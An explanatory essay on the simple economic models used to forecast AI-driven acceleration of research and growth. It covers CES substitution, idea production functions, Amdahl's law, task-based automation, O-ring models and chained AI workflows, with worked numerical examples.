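# How to judge simple economic models used to forecast AI-driven acceleration

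## What the models try to predict, and the economics they use

Economists and AI forecasters use small mathematical models to estimate how much artificial intelligence will speed up research and economic growth. These models convert a claim about what AI can do, such as half of a programmer's tasks, into a claim about progress, such as software improving twice as fast or national income growing 3% a year instead of 2%. They use a few equations, mostly old ones that growth economists developed to explain why rich countries kept getting richer. Anyone who applies them to AI has to choose a handful of input values.

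Forecasts made this way in 2026 differ widely. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates an American economy in which machines keep taking over tasks as they have since 1950, and growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors, and reaches a singularity (a date at which the growing quantity becomes infinite) within six years. But the two papers use closely related equations. Both assume that new ideas drive growth, that machines can take over part of the work of finding them, and that ideas get harder to find.

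### Faster AI research is one thing, faster growth another

Forecasts of "acceleration" can refer to the pace of AI research or to the growth of the whole economy, which is now much slower. A common measure of progress in AI research is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as it takes less computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). US economic growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026).

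The most dramatic forecasts about AI research concern a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the mechanism in two steps: AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Neither step depends on manufacturing, health care or sales to customers.

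An answer about AI research does not carry over to the whole economy, partly because software is a small part of what people buy, around 2% of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines did all the work of making software, instantly and without limit, GDP would rise by only about 2%, under a middling assumption about how well software can substitute for everything else.

AI's research skills may also fail to transfer to other work. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which helps to produce what the rest of the economy sells. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so research can accelerate while broad capability lags, perhaps because nobody has the data to teach AI the practical skills. Whether the economy follows depends on how much each improvement in algorithms adds to broad capability, and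 whether that contribution shrinks as algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this division a strong simplification. They think an acceleration would plausibly show up first in work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, and could later spread to other work.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the theoretical literature and concludes that automating production alone, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically even if people still did the research. Automating research alone might not transform the economy. Each kind of automation can speed up the other, since a richer economy buys more chips and more chips make better AI, but a forecaster has to model that link rather than assume it.

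### Production functions, cost shares and substitution

A production function is a formula for calculating output from the quantities of the inputs. For example, a workshop's daily output of chairs might be $Y = \sqrt{K \times L}$, where $K$ is the number of machines and $L$ is the number of workers. With 100 machines and 100 workers, it makes 100 chairs a day. Doubling both raises output to 200, but doubling only the machines raises it to about 141, because there are no additional workers to run the new machines.

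An input's cost share is the fraction of total spending that goes to it. If this workshop keeps its costs as low as it can, it spends half its money on wages and half on machines, and 1% more workers give it about 0.5% more chairs. Cunningham and colleagues prove more generally that when a firm minimises its costs, and doubling all inputs doubles output, an input's cost share equals the percentage rise in output from 1% more of that input. Economists rely heavily on this rule because company accounts show cost shares but not the effect of an extra worker. But the rule covers only small changes, so it may not apply if AI brings large ones.

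The elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another, matters for large changes. Suppose machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers. If firms respond by raising the ratio of machines to workers by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5; if they raise it by 2%, the elasticity is 2. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), an earlier version of their review, gives everyday examples. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since nobody wants extra left shoes at any price. Food and other goods have a low elasticity, so people spent a larger part of their income on food when it was scarce. Factory goods easily replace handmade goods, so people spent a larger part of their income on factory goods as they grew plentiful after the Industrial Revolution.

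Economists often assume a CES function, in which the elasticity is the same at every mix of inputs. For two equally important inputs it reads

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X_1^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. At exactly 1 the formula breaks down, and the limiting case is the square-root function of the workshop, which economists call Cobb-Douglas. Begin with one unit of each input, so that output is 1, then raise the first input to 100 units and leave the second alone:

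| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 units of the first input | Output with unlimited amounts of it | Its cost share at 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shoes) | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | unlimited | 50% |
| 2 | 30.25 | unlimited | 91% |

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits output. With an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in one input not quite doubles output, and even an infinite increase would add almost nothing more. The abundant input also becomes so cheap that hardly any spending goes to it. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other.

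An elasticity describes substitution between particular inputs, and quoting one without naming them causes much confusion. The task elasticity describes how well more of one task makes up for less of another, such as more coding for less testing. The compute-labour elasticity describes how well thinking work can replace computing power in AI research. A model can contain several elasticities. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can perfectly replace workers within any task that both can do, but the task elasticity is only 0.3, so AI replaces workers while the remaining human tasks hold back output.

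### Where growth comes from

Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in the quantity of inputs does not explain. Suppose output rises by 3% in a year, the workforce by 1% and the stock of machines by 2%, with half of all spending going to each input. Inputs then account for 1.5 points of growth, and the remaining 1.5 points are TFP growth. Nobody observes this remainder directly. If the true cost share of machines were 70%, inputs would account for 1.7 points and TFP growth would be 1.3.

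*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) lists other choices that change the figure, such as how economists measure workers' education and whether they attribute part of past growth to better allocation of resources. These choices affect how much growth economists attribute to new ideas, and therefore their estimate of how productive research has been.

To describe where new ideas come from, growth economists use an idea production function, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In the notation of Erdil and colleagues it is

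$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}.$$

The left side is the growth rate of technology $A$, which stands for TFP in a whole economy or algorithmic efficiency in AI. Research input $I$ may be the number of researchers, the money spent on research or, in AI, a combination of people and computing power. The constant $\theta$ only sets the scale.

The exponent $\lambda$ determines how much a larger research effort helps at a given moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate if $\lambda$ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if $\lambda$ is 0.5, because research is hard to split up and people get in each other's way.

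The exponent $\beta$ (beta) sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. If beta is 0, ideas don't get harder to find, and a constant number of researchers can sustain constant growth. If beta is 1, the same researchers produce half the original growth rate once technology has doubled, and if beta is 3, they produce an eighth of the original rate.

The returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$, are the ratio of the two exponents. When research input grows at a steady rate, technology growth settles at $r$ times that rate, the only rate at which the gain from extra input cancels the growing difficulty of research. So if $r$ is one third and research input grows by 4.5% a year, technology improves by 1.5% a year. Equivalently, $r$ is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

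Beta differs greatly between fields. A draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) puts it at only 0.2 for computer chips, 3.4 for the US economy as a whole and as much as 7.2 for corn yields, taking lambda as 1 throughout. Beta is low for chips even though the published paper found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The number of researchers rose so much because demand for better chips drew them in very fast, and beta is low because they made an enormous amount of progress.

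Some papers write the same equation in a different form. Jones and Tonetti, for example, put the absolute increase in ideas on the left side instead of the growth rate, and give the existing stock of ideas an exponent of −2. Dividing both sides by the stock gives a beta of 3, which with their lambda of 1 makes $r$ one third.

These exponents matter so much for AI because automation lets technology supply its own research input. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles effective research effort. Then $I$ rises in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. For example, with $\lambda = 1$, every doubling of technology raises the growth rate by 41% if $\beta = 0.5$ and halves it if $\beta = 2$.

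### What a toy model is for, and how it misleads

Solow wrote in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, the 1956 paper behind much of the economics above, that "all theory depends on assumptions which are not quite true." He thought the art lay in choosing simplifications that have little effect on the conclusions. He called an assumption "crucial" if the conclusions depend heavily on it, and he wanted crucial assumptions to be reasonably realistic.

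Solow's own target was the Harrod-Domar model, in which a growing economy keeps both its workers and its machines fully employed only if capital and the workforce happen to grow at the same rate. Suppose people save 10% of their income and each unit of yearly output takes four units of capital. Capital can then grow by 2.5% a year. If the workforce grows by 3%, unemployment rises, and if it grows by 2%, machines stand idle. Solow traced this result to the assumption that firms can never replace workers with machines or machines with workers, which means the elasticity of substitution between them is zero. When he used a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of one, the economy adjusted to any rate of workforce growth.

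Writing down a toy model makes such assumptions explicit. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that putting this argument into equations shows that it also requires diminishing returns and bottlenecks not to break the feedback loop. In the simplest measurable form of their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds one: the returns to research, the response of research effort to more capable AI, and the response of AI capability to better algorithms. They found almost no evidence on the second. Someone who distrusts the model can still use it to decide what to measure.

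A model with sound equations can still mislead if one of its inputs is wrong. Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over in each industry and when, so they asked ChatGPT for estimates, a step they call "heroic". On their figures, machines in US private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. The forecast depends on this gap between machines' and workers' rates of improvement. When they set it to 9.5 points, the figure for the computer industry, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

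A wrong functional form, meaning an equation of the wrong shape, is harder to catch because it can fit past data perfectly. Researchers usually take AI capability to be algorithmic efficiency times training compute, $C = A \times T$, and estimate $A$ as whatever compute does not explain, much as economists estimate TFP. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an extreme alternative, $C = \min(A, T) \times T$, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. The two formulas give identical results as long as $A$ is no greater than $T$. But if compute stays at 10 while automated research raises $A$ from 10 to 1,000, capability rises a hundredfold under the usual formula and does not change under the alternative.

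The worry has some basis. Work by Hans Gundlach and others shows that past algorithmic progress favoured large training runs, and Cunningham and colleagues find this work conclusive. But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because compute kept growing. If so, researchers with fixed compute would look for other kinds of algorithms.

Even a good equation with well-measured numbers can fail when a forecaster uses it far outside the data that calibrated it. In the example behind the table above, the first input rose a hundredfold. If it rises by only 1%, output goes up by 0.5% whether the elasticity is 0.5, 1 or 2. Forecasters can therefore hardly distinguish those cases using data on small changes, though at a hundredfold increase the outputs differ by a factor of fifteen. Jones and Tonetti's simulations show a similar problem. They cover three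 versions of the future, in which machines eventually take over every task, 3% of tasks stay human forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth becomes explosive in the first version and falls towards 0.5% a year in the second. When machines improve at their historical pace, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

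## Four ways to turn partial automation into a speed-up

If AI does half of a research team's work ten times faster, the usual formulas give an overall speed-up for the team of anywhere from 1 to 10. Most of that range comes from assumptions about how well extra output on one task can make up for less on another (the task elasticity) and whether people move to the remaining work when AI saves them time.

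### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that can run on many processors at once. The part that has to run in sequence takes as long as before. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this idea to people working with AI, treating the novel part of a project like the part of a program that has to run in sequence.

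The law follows from a time budget. Suppose a project takes a year, and AI speeds up a share $s$ of the work by a factor of $g$. That work now takes $s/g$ years and the rest still takes $1-s$ years. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/g}.$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $g = 10$, the project takes 0.55 years, a speed-up of 1.8. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take half a year, so the speed-up can't exceed 2. In general, it can't exceed $1/(1-s)$. Near that limit, faster AI hardly helps. Raising $g$ from 10 to 100 increases the speed-up only from 1.8 to 1.98, while raising $s$ from 50% to 90% with $g$ still at 10 increases it to 5.3.

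Amdahl's law applies only if the contents of the project stay the same. A team that can code ten times faster may write much more code, including tests it used to skip. Cunningham (2025) bounds this effect for people with a fixed amount of time. If the tasks are perfect complements, extra code adds nothing without more of everything else, and Amdahl's formula holds exactly. If they are perfect substitutes, the team can spend all its time on the task that AI speeds up and gain the full factor $g$. The speed-up in the example therefore lies between 1.8 and 10.

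### Letting tasks substitute for each other

The CES function covers the cases in between. Take a continuum of equally important tasks, spread one unit of working time evenly across them, and choose units so that each task starts with an output of 1. Total output is then

$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 Y_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma},$$

where $Y_i$ is the output of task $i$ and $\sigma$ is the task elasticity. AI multiplies output per hour by $g$ in a share $s$ of the tasks. Because the tasks start out equal, $s$ is also their cost share. If some tasks mattered more than others, the formulas below would need the cost share, not a count of tasks.

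Suppose that nobody can change tasks. The tasks with AI now produce $g$ each and the others still produce 1, so

$$Y = \left(s\,g^{\rho} + 1 - s\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

When the task elasticity is below 1, $\rho$ is negative, and $g^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as AI gets faster. The speed-up then approaches a ceiling of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

Now let people move. They use their time best when an extra hour is worth the same in every task. With a CES function, this means that they spend $g^{\sigma-1}$ hours on a task with AI for every hour on a task without it. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and AI is a hundred times faster, that is a tenth of an hour. They still get ten times as much output from the task as before per hour spent elsewhere, and they have more hours for the work that AI cannot do. Putting these hours into the CES function gives

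$$Y = \left(s\,g^{\sigma-1} + 1 - s\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad \text{with a ceiling of} \quad \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}.$$

Moving workers multiplies the ceiling by exactly $1/(1-s)$. Once the automated tasks need no human time, the whole workforce can work on the remaining tasks, and each of them gets $1/(1-s)$ times as many hours. For example, if AI does 90% of the work, the last 10% gets ten times as many hours.

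| Task elasticity | Ceiling at s = 0.9, people stay | Ceiling at s = 0.9, people move | Speed-up at s = 0.5 and g = 10, people stay | Speed-up at s = 0.5 and g = 10, people move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Amdahl's formula appears twice in this table. It is the CES result at a task elasticity of zero when people can move between tasks, as in the time budget above, where the team needs every task in fixed proportions and whoever finishes coding early helps with the testing. It is also the CES result at an elasticity of 0.5 when people stay on their own tasks, because $\rho$ is then −1. These two situations have little in common, so anyone who applies Amdahl's law to AI has made an assumption about substitution, perhaps without noticing.

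At a task elasticity of 1, moving time between tasks makes no difference, because the best division of time never changes. Output rises by a factor of $g^s$, or $\sqrt{10}$ in the example.

The speed-up can also approach its ceiling slowly as AI gets faster. With $s = 0.9$, AI that is 100 times faster gives an Amdahl speed-up of 9.2, close to the ceiling of 10. But at a task elasticity of 0.5 with mobile workers, the same AI gives a speed-up of 28 against a ceiling of 100, and AI that is 10,000 times faster gives 84.

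### Do people actually move?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in May 2026 that workers would move to the tasks AI hasn't automated. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job." In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans replies that lawyers might instead have less legal work to do, and firms might need fewer of them. The outcome depends partly on how much customers want to buy. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then become able to make ten each. If people still want only ten calculators a day, the firm needs one worker.

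The assumption that workers can move between tasks is more natural inside a single AI company, where managers can reassign staff and there is no shortage of research to do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a developer that divides its people and computing power among research tasks to get the most research done. Only humans can do some of the tasks, and the share of these tasks shrinks as AI improves. If workers can move, each halving of that share doubles the ceiling on the speed-up when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is zero, and quadruples it when the elasticity is 0.5. Slightly widening the range of tasks AI can do may therefore matter more than making it much faster at the tasks it already does.

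Across a whole economy, how easily workers can move between tasks probably depends on the time available, because an accountant can't become an electrician in a month. By default, *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI automation, lets workers move freely. Users can choose the opposite extreme, in which nobody moves, to see the worst case.

Jones and Tonetti use both exponents in the same paper. They estimate that free and unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2%, holding the output of everything else fixed. If the people and machines that now make software moved to other work, the same formula, at the same task elasticity of 0.5, would give about 4%. When they calculate how automation has raised labour productivity in the past, they do let workers move into the remaining tasks, and the exponent is $1/(1-\sigma)$.

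### Which tasks to count

A measured speed-up depends on the list of tasks used to measure it. In the example with a task elasticity of 1, where AI does half of the work ten times faster, the team would finish last year's list of tasks 1.8 times faster. But the team now chooses a different list, with ten times as much of the work that AI speeds up, and that list would take 5.5 times as long without AI. The true gain in value is between these two figures, at 3.2 times.

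Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) distinguish these three quantities in *Formal Uplift* and derive an inequality between them. They use the term "Cadillac tasks" for cases where the speed-up on new tasks greatly exceeds the gain in value. For example, someone might use AI to build a private website that would have taken a month by hand, but they would never have spent more than an afternoon on it. Counting this as a month of saved work would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

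John Gustafson made a version of this argument about computing in 1988. He proposed that people with a bigger computer usually take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner, so he measured speed-up on the bigger problem. His law gives a speed-up of 5.5 in the example above, where Amdahl's gives 1.8.

An estimate by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how such choices affect the result. Transcripts of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, suggested that tasks took 80% less time with its help, a fivefold speed-up. METR estimated that this would raise output by around 17%, using a weight of 0.11 on the affected tasks and a task elasticity of 1. Amdahl's law would give about 10% with the same speed-up and weight. METR thinks that even 17% is probably an overestimate, because the fivefold speed-up applies to the particular requests that people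 brought to Claude, which may not represent the broader categories of work that the calculation assigns them to.

### Costs decide which tasks machines take over

The formulas so far take the share $s$ as given. In the task-based model, which economists have used for years to study factories and computers, firms' decisions about costs determine it. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) describes automation in this model as using capital in place of labour in a widening range of tasks. This lowers costs and reduces the work available to displaced workers.

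Jones and Tonetti's version has a continuum of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1, and the output of each task is

$$Y_i = \psi_{ki} K_i + \psi_{\ell i} L_i.$$

Here $K_i$ and $L_i$ are the machines and workers on task $i$, and the two $\psi$ terms are their output per unit. Adding the two contributions makes machines and workers perfect substitutes within a task. An elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1 makes different tasks complements.

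Firms use whichever is cheaper. With wage $w$ and machine rental cost $r$, they automate task $i$ when

$$\frac{\psi_{ki}}{r} \geq \frac{\psi_{\ell i}}{w}.$$

Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and processes 10 invoices an hour, so each invoice costs $3. A machine that costs $80 an hour and processes 40 invoices an hour brings that down to $2, so the firm switches. If the machine processed only 20 an hour, each invoice would cost $4, and the firm would keep the clerk even though the machine is twice as fast. So evidence that AI can do a task faster than people is not enough to show that anyone will use it for that task.

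The speed-up also depends on the supply of machines. Suppose machines can do 90% of tasks as well as people can, and the task elasticity is 0.5. If there is one machine for every worker, firms automate only half of the tasks, and output is double what it would be without machines. If they automated 90%, they would spread the machines so thinly that output would rise by only 22%. With ten machines per worker, firms automate 90% of tasks, and output is 11 times its level without machines. With a thousand, it is 92 times that level, near the ceiling of 100 in the table above. The ceilings assume almost unlimited machines, which may be a fair assumption for software but is a poor one for robots or computer chips.

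This example also explains why the measured productivity of capital in US private business fell by 1% a year from 1950 to 2023, on Jones and Tonetti's figures, even though machines got much better. Automation spreads workers over fewer tasks and machines over more, so workers seem to become more productive and machines less productive.

Under the cost rule, a firm with a gradually improving machine switches to it when machine and worker cost the same. Jones and Tonetti prove that this switch adds nothing to TFP by itself. The gain comes later, as the machine improves at the task faster than the worker would have. The proof requires smooth progress, though. If a new AI model could suddenly do a task at a tenth of the worker's cost, the firm would gain immediately.

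The elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is higher than the task elasticity. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them in the tasks machines already do, and they also give machines new tasks. The task elasticity leaves out this second response. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as an upper limit on the task elasticity.

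Trammell and Korinek apply the cost rule to a machine that can do everything a worker can. Capital can serve either as ordinary equipment, which workers use, or as robots, which replace them, and one unit of capital makes a robot that does $\theta$ units of labour. If equipment receives a share $\alpha$ of income, firms start building robots only when capital per worker exceeds

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

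With $\alpha$ at one third and $\theta$ at 0.1, the threshold is five units of capital per worker. Below that, labour is too cheap to be worth replacing. As an economy accumulates equipment, wages rise, and robots eventually become worth using even if robot technology doesn't improve.

Economists disagree most about whether the task-based model should include new tasks. In *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016), innovation also creates new versions of tasks, in which people have the advantage, and these offset some of the displacement. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed. They argue that if every task is essential, adding one could easily lower output, since it adds another possible weak link. They treat an invention such as the GPS-guided tractor as a new way to do an old task, tilling the soil. Keeping the list fixed simplifies the model, but it also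 means assuming that people won't find new work that AI does badly.

### When the qualities of tasks multiply

Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993 takes its name from the rubber seals that became brittle in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Making a product takes $n$ steps, and the value of the result is the product of their qualities:

$$Y = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n.$$

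If a product takes ten steps, each with a 90% chance of going right, and one mistake ruins it, only 35% of attempts succeed. Perfecting five of the steps raises this to 59%, so the same number of attempts yields 1.7 times as many good products. Raising all ten steps from 90% to 95% helps about as much, giving 60%.

The O-ring model multiplies the quality of each step, which makes it a Cobb-Douglas function with a task elasticity of exactly 1. Economists often treat it as the same idea as "weak links", which imply a low elasticity. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, explains the O-ring theory as a limit that the most fragile part places on the speed of a whole process, and Jones and Tonetti trace their weak links to Kremer. With an elasticity of zero, the quality of the whole would equal the quality of its worst step, so perfecting five steps out of ten would gain nothing if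 the other five stayed at 0.9. In the O-ring model, making any one step 10% better makes the result 10% better, however bad the others are. The result is still limited because a probability can't exceed 1, so perfecting five steps leaves the risk in the other five unchanged.

The steps are still complements in another sense, since improving one is worth more when the others are good. If the other nine each have a 0.9 chance of success, raising the tenth from 0.9 to 1 adds almost four percentage points to the overall chance of success. If the other nine are at 0.5, the same improvement adds 0.02 points.

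### Concentrating on what is left

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add a worker with limited time. The worker divides $h$ hours among $n$ tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the hours it gets. A firm can rent a machine that does a task with fixed quality $\theta$. As Imas explains, a worker with no machines spends $h/n$ hours on each task. If the firm automates $k$ tasks, the worker spends $h/(n-k)$ hours on each of the others, and they get better. Writing $a$ for the quality that an hour of work adds, output goes from

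$$\left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^{n} \quad \text{to} \quad \theta^{k}\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}.$$

Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Because of it, a machine can raise output even if it does its tasks worse than the worker did. With ten tasks, automating five raises output as long as the machine's quality on them is more than half the worker's previous quality.

It also means that adoption can come in bundles. Suppose again that there are ten tasks, that the machine matches the worker's original quality, and that output starts at 1. Automating one task raises output to 2.6, automating three raises it to 12, and automating six raises it to 39. The first machine adds 1.6 to output and the fifth adds more than 10, because each machine frees time for tasks that already get more time thanks to earlier machines. If renting a machine costs 7 units of output per task, the firm does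 best with no machines. If the cost drops to 6.3, it does best with six. As machines got steadily cheaper, the firm would automate nothing for years and then automate six tasks at once.

These gains are hard to believe, and their size comes from the formula. If doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality, and the qualities multiply, a worker who spends twice as long on each of five tasks produces 32 times as much. In practice, quality usually levels off. A radiologist with twice as long for each scan might catch a few more tumours, but not twice as many. Extra time would still raise output if quality improved more slowly, but the model doesn't show by how much.

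Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, because machines raise the value of the tasks that people still do. They also find that adding up the share of a job's tasks exposed to AI overstates job losses when tasks are complements. Workers lose this protection once their last task is automated. Imas adds that a firm has the strongest reason to automate a task when it is the only one left, because doing so saves the whole wage. He therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose work is largely driving, than about management consultants, who do seven or eight different things.

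*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, explains bundled adoption differently. Performing a task often makes workers better at related ones, so they may keep doing some tasks that a machine could do in order to stay in practice. Automating the first few of these related tasks then has little effect on output, and automating the rest has a larger effect.

### Chains of steps

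The order of the work can matter as well. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps, all of which a firm has to complete. A person can do a step by hand, or ask an AI to do it and check the result. The firm can also let the AI do several steps in a row and have a person check only the last output. If the AI succeeds at each step with probability $q_i$, and checking takes time $t$, the expected human time for such a chain is

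$$\frac{t}{q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_m},$$

because the person has to repeat the request until every step goes right. The success rates multiply as in the O-ring model, but the firm pays for checking only once per attempt, however long the chain is.

Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check AI output | AI success rate | Cheapest way to do the step alone |
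|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand, 25 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand, 6 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI, 4.4 |

If the firm picks the method that uses the least human time for each step separately, the total is 35.4 units. A single chain takes 15.6, even though the AI fails at the second step 70% of the time. People do that step better, but the firm still gives it to the AI because having a person do it would lose the large time saving on the first step. A forecast that looks at each step separately would predict that AI does only one of the three steps and would miss most of the speed-up.

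The result depends heavily on quick checking. The chain needs about four attempts on average, and the calculation assumes that each check takes 4 units of time, regardless of the chain's length. If each extra step added 3 units to every check, the chain would take 39 units and the firm would be better off without it. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains could take longer to check, but leave this out for simplicity. They argue that chaining still saves time if the extra checking takes less time than doing the added step separately, which is a hard condition to meet when the AI often fails.

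Chains also make the order of steps in a workflow matter. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the good and bad steps alternate, the firm uses no AI, and the job takes 28 units of time. If the two good steps are adjacent, the AI does them in a chain, and the job takes about 24. AI has to succeed at its better steps 75% of the time to be worth using when the steps alternate, but only 61% of the time when those steps are adjacent. A teacher preparing a lecture can hand research, slides and examples to AI as one block, while in tutoring the same activities come between exchanges with the student.

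As AI improves, the gains therefore arrive unevenly. One small improvement might change nothing, and the next might make a whole chain worthwhile and lead the firm to reorganise. To see whether real workplaces fit this picture, Demirer and colleagues combined American data on the tasks in each occupation with records of how people use Claude. They found that AI does consecutive steps much more often than would happen by chance, and that it is more likely to do a given kind of step when it also does the neighbouring ones. AI does a smaller share of the work where the steps suited to it are scattered through a workflow. The occupational data did not record the order of tasks, so they asked a language model to supply it, and they got similar results from business processes whose order practitioners had documented. These patterns support the idea that neighbouring steps matter, but they don't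 show how much time chaining saves.

In this model, a task elasticity can also differ between a single firm and the whole economy. Every firm needs all its steps in fixed proportions, so the elasticity inside a firm is zero. But Demirer and colleagues show that if firms differ in how they deploy AI, their combined output can follow a CES function of manual labour, AI-assisted labour and capital. When some inputs become cheaper, the firms that use them heavily grow and others shrink, so the economy substitutes towards those inputs even though no firm does. An elasticity that fits a whole economy may therefore be far too high for a single research team.

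## The case that bottlenecks keep acceleration slow

Economists who expect AI to speed up growth only slowly usually begin with history. US growth stayed near 2% a year while electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet took over work that people used to do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago, and asked how to reconcile that process with such steady growth. Charles Jones, one of the three, has since raised the pessimistic possibility that the great inventions only kept growth from slowing, and that AI will do the same for a while longer.

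People can hold this view and still think AI is improving fast. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI, yet consider growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. That would be at least double the usual rate, so "slow" here can range from no change to growth that would have astonished economists a few years ago.

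Jones and Tonetti have worked out the argument in the most detail. They released a new version of their paper in November 2026, but the numbers below come from their March draft unless another date is given.

### How much past growth came from automation

Automation can account for most growth even though a smooth switch from worker to machine adds nothing to TFP when it happens. For example, a firm might rent a machine on the day its cost per invoice falls to $3, the same as a clerk's. If the machine then improves 3.6% a year faster than the clerk, ten years later it processes for $2.11 an invoice that would cost $3 with the clerk.

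Jones and Tonetti compare this with measuring how much new companies contribute to growth. The contribution is almost nothing if you count only the first year of Apple and Google, but nearly all of growth if you count everything that companies founded since 1900 have ever done.

For a whole economy, the accounting comes down to one equation:

$$\text{TFP growth} = b + s_K \times m.$$

Here $b$ is baseline growth, which combines people's improvement at their own tasks with growth from any source unrelated to machines. $s_K$ is the cost share of machines, and $m$ is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, the formula gives $-0.1 + 0.35 \times 3.6$, or about 1.2% a year.

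This total matches the measured growth rate by construction, because $m$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The important estimate is $b$. Labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, rose by 2.3% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which concentrated workers on fewer tasks. At a task elasticity of 0.3, this alone would have raised labour productivity by 2.4% a year (1.7 divided by 0.7), which leaves no growth to be explained by people getting better at their tasks. Jones and Tonetti find this believable, since a graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting a matrix today than in 1950.

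Strictly, −0.1 is an upper limit on $b$ and 3.6 is a lower limit on $m$. Both limits hold only if the tasks that machines take over use at least as much labour as the average task that people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

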